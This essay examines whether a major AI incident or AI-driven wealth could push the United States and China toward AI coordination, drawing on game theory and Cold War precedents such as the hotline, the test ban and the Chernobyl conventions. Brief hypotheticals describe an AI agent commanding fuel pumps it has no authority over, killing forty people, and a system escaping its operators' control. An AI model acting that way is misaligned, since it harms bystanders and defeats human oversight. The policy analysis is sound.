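# Whether a major AI incident or economic gains could bring the United States and China to coordinate on AI

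## What is a catalytic incident, and what might it change?

A catalytic incident is an event that causes or hastens a negotiation. In both arms control and environmental diplomacy, governments have sometimes negotiated after a disaster or a scare. People who work on AI policy ask whether an AI accident could lead the United States and China to negotiate too. A second hope is that AI could make both countries so much richer that neither would have much reason to take large risks to finish first.

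A serious AI-caused incident could push the United States and China into negotiating on AI. It could also speed up the race if each government takes the incident as proof of how powerful the technology is, or as an attack by the other, and spends more to stay ahead. The wealth AI creates could likewise weaken or strengthen the motive to race. A country that expects to grow several times richer whether it comes first or second gains little by getting there a year earlier. But a bigger prize may also be more worth winning, especially for a government that cares about relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with its rival. The effect of this wealth therefore depends largely on prize-sharing, which is any arrangement that guarantees part of the gains to the side that comes second.

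### The two parties and the race

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI models are American or Chinese, so an agreement that left out either country would miss much of the development it aimed to govern. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest reading *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* as an answer to how the United States and China would each check that the other was following a bilateral agreement. They also describe a situation in which no such agreement would be necessary. If the United States kept its lead through export controls on AI chips and very strong protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it could control the most advanced development through domestic law, at least in the short term. That option is weaker if China is close behind.

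A race here means competition in which each side gives up some safety for speed because it fears the other will get there first. A laboratory might cut the testing of a new model from three months to three weeks because a rival is about to release one, or an army might field an autonomous system before its engineers understand how it fails. Much competition is not a race in this sense, since two firms can compete over prices and customers for years without either skipping a test.

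The strength of the fear depends on where officials think the race leads. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements into three doctrines: dominance, extinction and replacement. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect AI systems to eventually do most AI research themselves, so that even a small lead grows. They expect the leader to then turn its better systems into weapons and industrial output, until it can easily neutralise every opponent's defences. On this view, the first-mover advantage, meaning what a side gains by deploying a decisive AI system before the other, is close to total. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect similar speed but think nobody is on track to keep such systems under control, so the winner would suffer along with everyone else. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over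 many human tasks without overturning the military or economic order.

People who hold these views would interpret the same incident differently. If a system escaped its operators' control, an official who believes in dominance might see a weapon that needs better handling, while one who fears extinction would see the start of what they had predicted. Amadori and colleagues note that the boundaries between the doctrines are porous and that many experts hedge between them, so an incident could shift some opinion in either direction.

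### Harm, near miss and capability shock

Actual harm is the most obvious trigger. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent that schedules ships for a logistics company starts sending commands to fuel pumps it has no authority over, in both Long Beach and Shanghai, and forty people die in the resulting fires.

A near miss is an event that could have caused grave harm but did not. Suppose an AI system at an American command centre classifies a Chinese weather rocket as a missile during a naval stand-off and drafts a response. A duty officer remembers a public notice of the launch and cancels the alert with four minutes to spare.

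A capability shock is alarm caused by what a new system can do, before it has done serious harm. For example, a laboratory might report that its unreleased model found working ways into the control software of most of the world's large power grids in one weekend of closed testing.

Writers on AI risk often speak of a "warning shot", an AI-caused harm or near miss, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger. The port fires and the false alarm would both qualify. The grid test would not, since nothing went wrong in it. This makes the capability shock the most ambiguous of the triggers, because a government might want the same capability that frightens it. Deaths attract attention without anyone having to explain why they matter, but they also lead people to look for someone to blame, and they may blame the other country. A near miss inside a military command may thoroughly frighten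 the government that suffered it, but because of secrecy its rival may never hear of it.

### Five levels of coordination

"Coordination" can mean anything from an annual meeting to foreign inspectors in a data centre, so a claim that an incident would produce it is hard to test without knowing which level is meant. The levels below are listed roughly from least to most demanding.

| Level | What the two governments do | What each gives up |
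|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks | Officials meet to discuss AI risks | Time, and some political cover at home |
| 2. Incident channel | They agree on a line through which one government can warn or question the other about an AI incident | Little, unless it has to answer an awkward question |
| 3. Duties to notify | Each must tell the other about certain incidents or tests | Secrecy about its own failures |
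| 4. Shared rules of conduct | Both accept the same limits on use, such as no AI attacks on hospitals | Some freedom of action |
| 5. Verified limits on development | Both cap or stop some AI development and let the other check | Speed, secrecy about facilities, possibly a lead |

In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel on advanced AI, which the Trump administration officially calls "super intelligence". These measures belong to the two lowest levels.

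The order is open to dispute. Levy, Young and Zurn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, surveyed research on international regimes, the agreed rules and procedures by which states govern a particular issue. They hypothesize that rules requiring an action are the most contested, prohibitions less so, and rules permitting an action much less, but no replicated findings support this. If it holds for AI, a duty to report one's own accidents (level 3) could be harder to negotiate than a ban on some uses (level 4), even though the ban looks like the larger concession.

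Verification, the highest level of coordination, would let each side check that the other was keeping an agreement. Scher and Thiergart worked out what it would involve for a cap on large training runs. Inspectors would first have to locate the AI chips by visiting data centres, counting the hardware and installing cameras to catch any removal. Each data centre would then keep a register of what its chips had done, and a verifier would re-run some of the declared work in a facility that both countries trusted. Finally, the operator would have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. Because developers can spread one training run over many sites, inspectors might have to watch clusters of 5,000 chips or fewer. With access, simple inspections could begin at once, but in late 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods still needed years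 of research and development.

### From shock to agreement

An incident leads to a working agreement only if six steps succeed. People have to notice the event, the two governments need a shared account of its cause, and somebody must have a proposal ready. Leaders must be willing to bargain, their negotiators must produce a text that both governments will sign, and both sides must then comply. If the steps were independent and each had an 80% chance of success, all six would succeed only about a quarter of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). These odds are invented, but they illustrate why a dramatic event can easily fail to produce an agreement.

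Thomas Birkland, an American political scientist, has contributed most to the study of the first step. In this literature, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful, widely noticed event that moves a problem up the political agenda. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) uses natural disasters and industrial accidents to examine systematically an effect that others had mostly just mentioned. Most of the events changed the dominant issues in their field, and they could lead interest groups to mobilise. Birkland's *After Disaster* covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

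This is good evidence that disasters get attention, but it comes from domestic politics, where one public and one legislature react to one event. An AI incident would have to get the attention of two governments, one of which controls its country's press. The theory also fits some triggers better than others. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a college textbook chapter, separates focusing events from indicators, which are figures that change over time, such as deaths from opioid addiction. Officials often ignore indicators, and interest groups or agencies pick out the ones that support policies they already favour. A startling score on a test of a new model is more like an indicator than a focusing event such as an earthquake, so a capability shock may get attention only from specialists.

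Public attention to an incident does not settle what caused it. Birkland found that after a focusing event, groups often worked to expand the issue or to contain it. After an AI accident, the developer, its investors, and any ministry that uses the same system would probably try to contain it. Rival governments might also disagree about the cause. In the hypothetical port fires, American investigators might conclude that the agent malfunctioned, while Chinese investigators suspect that somebody tampered with the model. If neither side changes its view, the United States would want safety rules while China would want compensation or revenge.

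Joseph Nye's idea of "nuclear learning" concerns this step, in which officials change their beliefs after new information or experience. Learning is simple when they find better means to the same ends, and complex when they revise the ends. *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye 1987) examined five areas of the superpowers' nuclear relationship: the destructive power of the weapons, problems of controlling them, their spread to other states, the stability of the arms race and the structure of deterrent forces. The superpowers learned more in some areas than in others. Learning helped rules to develop, and the rules in turn affected what each side learned.

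Nye's evidence is historical interpretation of a single rivalry, supported by interviews with American officials and conversations with Soviet academics. Some of his examples are a warning against expecting everyone to draw the same lesson from a frightening technology. In 1965 a Soviet general, Talenskii, concluded that nobody could any longer treat thermonuclear war as an instrument of politics; a lieutenant colonel, Rybkin, warned that ruling out victory in advance was harmful because it led to moral disarmament. Two decades later the US Air Force learned another way to deploy missiles from its rival. After watching the Soviet Union base them on railway cars in garrisons, it decided that doing the same might be safe enough.

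The political effect of a shock may also be gone before governments have finished learning from it. Governments learn slowly, from knowledge, study and experience, as Nye (2011) put it in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* when he applied the idea to cyber technology.

The idea that a proposal must be ready comes from John Kingdon, another American political scientist, who described policy-making as three largely separate streams. In the first, officials come to recognise problems. In the second, specialists draft and trade solutions, often for years and often before anyone in power wants them. The third is political and includes elections, the public mood and changes of personnel. A policy window is the short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Advocates use it to attach a solution they have long promoted to the problem of the day. Kingdon based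 the model largely on interviews with people around American federal health and transport policy in the 1970s. Birkland's work grew out of this model. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an overview of the research on focusing events, traces the concept to Kingdon's streams and adds that such events operate differently at different times and in different policy fields.

Kingdon's model has not explained well why so many policies stay the same for long periods, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones attributed this stability to a "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who has institutional access to it. If defence and intelligence agencies hold the monopoly over AI policy towards China, or the equivalent bodies in Beijing hold it there, they will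 probably handle an AI accident as a security threat, and a draft treaty prepared by another ministry will go unused. A bilateral agreement also needs policy windows to be open in both countries at once, and an election or another crisis may close Washington's before Beijing's opens.

### Would leaders be willing to bargain?

Even if both governments agree on what went wrong and have a good draft agreement, a leader still has to prefer an agreement to being ahead in AI. Game theory gives the simplest explanation of why two governments that both dislike a race may race anyway. In the tables that follow, each government either holds back or races. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China. The numbers are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

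In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The payoffs are the same for China, so each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, though both would get 3 if they held back. Promises do not help, because if one country keeps its promise to hold back, the other gets 4 by breaking its own. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating or the prospect of many later rounds in which the other side can retaliate.

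In an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too.

| Assurance game | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now the best reply to restraint is restraint (4 against 3), and the best reply to racing is still to race (2 against 1). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the result depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability American leaders assign to China holding back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is worth more when *p* is above one half. If American leaders accept the dominance doctrine and rate being left behind at −2 instead of 1, that threshold rises to four fifths. A government can then sincerely want restraint and still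 race because it is only 70% sure that the other side will hold back.

An incident matters to the extent that it changes these payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a disaster might persuade both governments that any race endangers both countries, whether one races or both do. If that danger lowers each country's payoff from a race by 2 points, mutual restraint is still worth 3, but racing alone is now worth 2, a mutual race 0, and lone restraint −1. The dilemma has become an assurance game, in which an agreement is possible but not guaranteed, because mutual racing is also stable. But the incident might equally convince both governments that the winner of the race will be stronger than they had thought. The payoff for racing alone might then rise from 4 to 6, making the dilemma worse. Economic gains can also raise the payoff for mutual restraint, if both countries would benefit under restraint,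 or the payoff for racing alone, if the gains go only to the winner.

In practice, neither government knows which payoff table describes its situation or how the other values the outcomes. Formal race models add degrees of risk and partial information, but the basic distinction between payoff tables already affects the design of an agreement. Levy and colleagues class the prisoner's dilemma as a collaboration problem, in which the incentive to cheat makes compliance mechanisms a central concern. They also report that conflicts over values are the hardest to settle, while conflicts over goods that each side judges in absolute terms are relatively easy. By that standard, talks are promising if the two governments treat AI as a source of income, but very unpromising if they treat it as a contest between political systems. Leaders must also bargain at home, so one who is privately ready for restraint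 may lack the political or military support for it.

### From a signed text to compliance

Oran Young, a political scientist who studied how states set up rules for fisheries, wildlife and pollution, made the best-known claim about shocks at the negotiating stage. His 1989 article *The politics of international regime formation* derives hypotheses about why some negotiations succeed where similar ones fail, including that outside shocks or crises raise the chance of agreement. His cases include the 1986 conventions on nuclear accidents, which followed the Chernobyl reactor disaster. Other factors helped here too. Legal work done before the accident had prepared the way for the conventions, and Young highlights the role of Hans Blix, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, in promoting them.

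Young describes his use of the hypotheses as preliminary. He also assumes that environmental regimes are not fundamentally different from others, which is the weak point in applying his work to AI. States that share a river or a fish stock may care mostly about absolute gains, but two military rivals with a technology that could decide a war have much more reason to care about relative gains. Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues raise a separate worry in their work on "nonregimes", the issues on which states tried and failed to agree or never tried, and they call for systematic study of the failures. Anyone who starts with treaties and looks for a crisis before each one will usually find it, but will miss the crises that no treaty followed.

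Shocks can damage existing agreements, as Young himself notes. The northern fur seal population fell sharply in the 1980s, and the United States refused to ratify a 1984 protocol that would have extended the long-standing treaty on seal hunting. Many observers attributed the refusal to the decline and to animal-rights advocates' view that the treaty was inadequate. An AI accident could likewise discredit an incident channel that had failed to prevent it. Unrelated events can also hinder or help negotiations. Levy and colleagues cite the outbreak of war in 1914, which halted talks on the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard for six years. The Soviet wish to appear cooperative during the European security conference of the 1970s, by contrast, gave impetus to the 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution.

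Timing may be the largest obstacle at this stage. Levy and colleagues note that two decades or more often pass between an issue reaching the international agenda and an agreement on it, but a policy window is short. An incident could help complete an agreement within that window if it comes late in the process, when drafts exist and officials on both sides know each other. This is much harder if the incident has to start the process.

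States may sign an agreement and still not comply with it. Levy and colleagues use the term "dead letter regimes" for explicit rules that the parties do not actually rely on, and cite the many truces in Bosnia. They also report that when East-West relations deteriorated between 1979 and 1984, the existing arrangements on incidents at sea and nuclear non-proliferation survived without serious damage. Efforts on military confidence-building in Europe and the working conditions of foreign journalists, which had never become regimes, clearly suffered. States may write firm rules only where they already agree, which could explain the difference. Even so, the contrast suggests that talks alone, the lowest level of coordination, would be the first to break down in a dispute over Taiwan or trade.

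A weak first agreement can become a strong one. Levy and colleagues consider the initial agreements on the ozone layer, the Mediterranean and the Baltic grossly inadequate to the problems they addressed, but in each case the parties tightened the rules as they learned more. Levy and colleagues expect agreements to grow this way when they include a procedure for revising their own rules, and negotiators can write such a procedure into even a modest incident channel.

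## When have crises and accidents brought rival powers to agree?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed every agreement in the table below after a crisis, a run of accidents or a disaster. The levels are the five steps of coordination described earlier, from talks (1) to verified limits on development (5).

| Event | Agreement | Time between them | Level | What the agreement left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
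| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline memorandum, 20 June 1963 | Just under 8 months | 2 | Any duty to use the line |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963 | About 9 months | 4 | Underground tests, missiles, warheads |
| Collisions and close passes at sea, 1960s | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 25 May 1972 | Over 4 years from the first US proposal | 4 | Territorial waters, the size of either fleet |
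| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two nuclear accident conventions, 26 September 1986 | 5 months | 3 | Reactor safety standards, nuclear weapons |

Three of these gaps are short when measured from the event to the signature, but most of the subjects had already been under discussion for years.

### Test-ban talks before the missile crisis

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) includes a declassified American military analysis from May 1954, which found that a bomb of this size contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger human life. The fallout reached Marshall Islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation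 contributed to the death of one of the crew.

Bravo resembles an AI accident more closely than the missile crisis does, because a new technology far exceeded its designers' predictions and harmed bystanders from another country. It put nuclear testing on the international agenda. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" the same year. Duck of Minerva's *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* recounts how non-nuclear states steadily took up the idea. The Soviet Union proposed a test ban in May 1955, but as part of a disarmament plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases. Kimball and Boese (2003) treat the proposals of those years as mostly propaganda in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Meanwhile, the US Atomic Energy Commission denied that atmospheric tests harmed anyone's health. Testing continued, and the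 three nuclear powers held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958.

The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 was a different kind of shock, and it helped to start serious talks on a nuclear test ban. President Eisenhower responded by giving scientists a larger role in the White House, and some of them used it to argue that a test ban was verifiable and good for the United States. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests, which put Washington under great pressure to respond. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year, and negotiations opened on 31 October.

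The resulting moratorium covered every kind of test, so it restrained weapons development more than the 1963 treaty would. But the negotiators could not agree on inspections, because seismic instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In January 1959 American science advisers announced new data that made the problem look much worse. The Air Force office behind the data had counted too many small Soviet earthquakes, and Soviet delegates rightly challenged the figures. But the work was so secret that it took several years for a reassessment to find the error.

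A political dispute lay behind the technical one. Eisenhower wanted inspectors partly to get "qualified observers" inside a closed society, which was what Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, feared. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was.

Two crises then set the talks back. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had narrowed their differences to the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of settling these points at the Paris summit. In September 1961, during the confrontation over Berlin, Moscow resumed testing, ending a general test moratorium that had lasted nearly three years. After the third Soviet explosion, Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume, explaining to his UN ambassador that the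 Soviets "had spit in our eye three times". CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes the moratorium as a success that ended in failure.

A Soviet diplomat gave an American colleague another reason for Moscow's decision. He said the United States had conducted more than a hundred tests (the true figure was nearer 200) and the Soviet Union only 70. In 1958, a panel of American advisers under the physicist Hans Bethe had told Eisenhower that a ban would preserve important technical advantages for the United States. A freeze favors the side that is ahead when it begins, so the side that is behind has more reason to end it.

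The terms of the eventual compromise had been proposed before the Cuban missile crisis. The West offered a ban on atmospheric tests only in April 1959 and again in September 1961. In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with an indefinite moratorium on underground tests and no inspections, and the West refused. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties, one banning all tests and the other banning them in the same three environments but allowing them underground. Moscow quickly rejected both. In a letter of 28 September, *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) took up Kennedy's call for a serious effort to reach an agreement by 1 January. If Khrushchev had accepted the limited draft that August, the treaty would have preceded the crisis that is often credited with producing it.

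### The hotline

The crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, had a more direct effect on communications. Both governments had already proposed better communications before the crisis, according to the history that accompanies the text of the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which set up the hotline. In April 1962 an American draft disarmament treaty called for "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government. In July the Soviet Union added improved communications to its own draft, but it would not separate them from the rest of its programme for general disarmament, so the two governments still had no better line when the crisis began.

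In a December 1962 paper, the United States listed several measures for reducing the risk of war that it and the Soviet Union could adopt together or separately. The two countries signed the hotline agreement six months later. The hotline was a teleprinter link by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each government promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither promised to send a warning or to answer one. The United States had argued in its paper that it was unnecessary to specify in advance every situation in which the line might be used, and leaving this open also gave the two sides less to disagree about.

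PNND, a network of parliamentarians who work on disarmament, calls the crisis the "final, compelling impetus" for the hotline. That seems right. The idea was older, but the crisis had exposed the problem that the hotline fixed, and the two sides still lacked only the willingness to take up the hotline on its own. The United States used the line during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and the line was used again during the 1973 war.

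### Did the missile crisis produce the test ban?

On 28 October 1962, the day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he and Kennedy both wrote about disarmament. Kennedy wanted to give priority to questions about the spread of nuclear weapons and to "the great effort for a nuclear test ban", according to the *Editorial Note* on the exchange from the US State Department's Office of the Historian. In December Khrushchev accepted the principle of inspections on Soviet soil.

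Khrushchev's offer to allow two or three inspections a year was a real concession, but it did not lead to a comprehensive treaty. The Americans asked for eight to ten, though Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five. Talks in New York failed in January 1963, and in March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection. Five months after coming close to nuclear war, the two countries were still two inspections a year apart, even by Kennedy's private minimum. Burr and Montford doubt that agreeing on a number would have produced a comprehensive treaty.

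The change came in early summer. Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had been exchanging secret letters, and on 10 June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington that Khrushchev praised warmly. On 2 July Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban in the three environments, which made inspections unnecessary. The American delegation still hoped for a comprehensive ban when it reached Moscow. Its members telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew, whose expertise such a ban would have required, but Kimball and Boese report that nobody answered. Negotiators finished the limited treaty in ten days.

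Historians and participants disagree about how much of this to attribute to Cuba. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission at the time, treats the crisis as central. The summary of his book *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban* says trust between the two leaders grew gradually, beginning with the crisis's peaceful end. Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, call the treaty "a direct response" to concern about environmental damage from testing. An essay in The New York Review of Books doubts that public opinion alone would have been enough, and also credits the shock of Cuba and Khrushchev's desperate need to escape the cost of the arms race.

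The historian Marc Trachtenberg traces the test ban mainly to the dispute over Germany, and Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adopts his account. In this account, Moscow had been putting pressure on West Berlin because it feared a West German bomb. After his failure in Cuba, Khrushchev concluded that confrontation could achieve nothing more, and the test ban became part of an unwritten settlement under which West Germany would find it much harder to develop nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. Burr and Montford give more weight to China. Kennedy wanted to hold back or at least isolate the Chinese nuclear programme, and his negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev hoped to use the treaty against Beijing as well. The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing worsened in the same weeks that the treaty took shape.

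Fear of fallout explains why a ban on atmospheric tests was worth having, but it had been strong since 1954, so it does little to explain why agreement came in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet quarrel with China fit the date better. The West had already offered a three-environment ban, so the main question is why Moscow changed its mind. Trachtenberg's account is the most persuasive here because it explains both what Khrushchev stood to gain from the treaty and why he would stop confronting the West. The evidence supports the claim that the crisis hastened the test ban, but does not show that there would have been no treaty without it. Kennedy and Khrushchev may also have gone through what Nye calls nuclear learning, but if so they learned different amounts about different things, since Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections in July 1963.

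### The arms race after 1963

The treaty ended American, British and Soviet atmospheric tests, as its supporters among the public most wanted, and removed most of a serious health risk. Burr and Montford cite a tentative official estimate from 2001 that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. France and China did not sign, and together they went on to hold more than 70 atmospheric tests.

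The Limited Test Ban Treaty did not slow the development of weapons. Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs of Staff to support the treaty in the Senate, and he won them over by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The United States also kept ships, aircraft and staff ready to resume atmospheric testing until 1993, at a cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion. By the time testing stopped, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, the United States had conducted 1,030 tests and the Soviet Union 715.

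Missile building also continued. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told the Senate that the ban might even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground. He privately urged the West German chancellor to keep expanding his forces. The Soviet Union had learned from the crisis how weak it was. At the time, the United States had 5,100 deliverable nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had 300, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* (2013). The two sides agreed to freeze their launchers for intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles in 1972, almost ten years after the crisis and only after Moscow had reached approximate parity in missile launchers. The freeze did not cover the shorter-range missiles that the Soviet Union had sent to Cuba.

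The treaty may also have made further limits harder to reach. Kimball and Boese argue that it reduced public pressure for a comprehensive test ban by ending the most visible and most hated part of the arms race. Diplomats did not complete a comprehensive test ban treaty until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

### Collisions at sea

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, their aircraft passed dangerously close, and crews made threatening movements towards each other. The historian David Winkler attributes these incidents to the naval build-up that the Soviet Union began in response to the Cuban missile crisis, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, which summarises his book.

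The United States proposed talks in March 1968. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two navies negotiated in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's Moscow summit. An encyclopedia entry, *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says that after serious collisions in April 1970 and October 1971 "it was obvious something had to be done". The dates only partly fit this account, because the United States had proposed talks two years before the first of these collisions and the Soviet Union had accepted almost a year before the second. The April 1970 collision might have helped persuade the Soviet Union to accept seven months later.

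Politics probably did as much as the incidents to set the date. The Naval Institute's account cites Nixon's early push to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which showed Moscow that he was serious about arms control, and the summit gave both sides an occasion to sign. The incidents were therefore the reason for an agreement, but political conditions made it possible at that time. Pressure for it built slowly, through a series of events that worried naval officers, and no single collision alarmed the public as Chernobyl later did.

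Those officers also negotiated the agreement. The two naval staffs needed only two sessions of nine days each, and they kept the talks away from political attention. They agreed on steps to avoid collisions and on not interfering with each other's formations, which let each navy protect its own crews without giving up any ships. Each still treated the other as a likely enemy. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996) records that in March 1971, seven months before the first session, the head of the US Navy told a Senate committee that in a conventional war with the Soviet Navy "we would lose".

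The rules did not always hold. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States sent the USS *Harlan County* to observe Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States claimed that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the agreement six times in eight days, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). It could make this accusation only because the two countries had agreed on rules, and the agreement survived the dispute. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* shows that eleven other NATO members also signed similar agreements with Moscow.

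The United States and China have borrowed from both models. In January 1998 they agreed to consult each other on military safety at sea, and in April they signed a hotline agreement, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Both governments are therefore familiar with having a crisis line between them, even if one for AI is new.

### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Exactly five months later, a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions, one on notification and one on assistance. The first took effect within about a month and the second by the end of February 1987.

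Under the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a member state must report any accident that has released radioactive material, or probably will, if the release may cross a border and matter for another country's safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident to the affected states, either directly or through the IAEA. Under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, states tell the agency what experts and equipment they could offer, but each state still decides whether to help when another asks.

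Chernobyl is the clearest case of an event that hastened an agreement. Agreement followed sooner than in the other cases, the conventions addressed the failure that had angered the Soviet Union's neighbours, and nothing else explains why governments acted in September 1986. The accident created the demand for the conventions, but the legal groundwork that Young describes was already in place.

The conventions also required little of the states that joined them. A state whose accident stays within its own borders has no duty to report it. Neither convention sets safety standards for reactors or gives foreign inspectors access to them. The list of facilities in the United Nations' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) includes reactors, waste plants and the isotopes that power some satellites, but not nuclear weapons. A separate article deals with "other nuclear accidents".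 The Soviet Union could therefore sign without exposing anything about its military programme.

### What made these agreements possible?

In each case, negotiators reached agreement by leaving out the hardest dispute between the two sides. They separated the hotline from general disarmament talks and left underground tests out of the test ban. Naval officers discussed how ships should behave, not how many each side should have. This is encouraging for the prospect of some AI agreement but discouraging for the fifth level, because even after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow could not agree on how to check what the other did inside its own facilities.

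The rules that rival powers adopted were mostly ones that each side could check from outside. When the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, American acoustic sensors detected the explosion almost at once, and analysts could estimate its size that afternoon. At sea, a captain can see when another ship cuts across his bow. Radiation from Chernobyl reached Swedish detectors before Moscow announced the accident, so a government that hides a large release can expect its neighbours to find out.

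A shared interest in restraining other countries also helped, at least in 1963. Cameron sees the arms control of that decade as a way for the superpowers to preserve their joint dominance, which a West German or Chinese bomb would have weakened. The United States and China might have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorist groups or smaller states, which they could pursue without much trust in each other. However, Chinese leaders have their own memory of the 1963 treaty, which stood to isolate China and which China regarded as superpower hypocrisy.

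### Where the likeness to AI fails

Underground nuclear testing is a better comparison for AI training than atmospheric testing. An atmospheric test is hard to hide, but a company can train an AI model in an ordinary-looking data centre without any signal that sensors abroad would recognise. The outward signs of underground tests were also ambiguous, experts disagreed about how much cheating they would catch, and only intrusive inspections could resolve the uncertainty. The superpowers left underground testing out of the treaty. The verification methods that Scher and Thiergart describe might eventually make an AI limit easier to check, but they would require the kind of access that Khrushchev refused.

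Even when inspectors have access, a limit on numbers can miss changes in capability. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, and the strategist Thomas Schelling complained in 1985 that negotiators had argued about numbers while accuracy, readiness and speed of delivery kept changing. An AI agreement that counted chips could similarly fail if developers learned to build more capable models with the same hardware.

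The superpowers' governments controlled the weapons and warships that these agreements restrained, and in 1986 states already ran or licensed their reactors. In the United States, private companies develop most of the leading AI systems, and their staff would usually be the first to notice an accident. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an accident that a company has not reported, so an international duty to notify would also require a domestic duty for companies to report to the government. Companies might resist reporting for commercial reasons, which navies did not have.

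The economic stakes also differ. In 1963, some American officials wanted the test ban to allow "peaceful" nuclear explosions, and the Atomic Energy Commission hoped to blast a new canal across Panama. A White House adviser pointed out that the canal would take dozens or hundreds of explosions, which no real test ban could allow. The negotiators in Moscow quickly dropped the proposed exemption, which they could do because hardly anyone's income depended on nuclear excavation. Much of the investment in AI depends on its civilian uses, so limiting development would cost both countries far more than giving up the canal.

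Finally, AI changes much faster than these negotiations moved. The test ban was signed nine years and five months after Castle Bravo, and the bombs of 1963 were still recognisably the same technology. The same interval before October 2026 goes back to May 2017, a month before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

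## When have disasters failed to produce agreement?

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch hurt nobody. Its main effect was to speed up the arms race, though it also helped to start the test-ban talks. Other shocks have led to years of denial or to quarrels over who was at fault.

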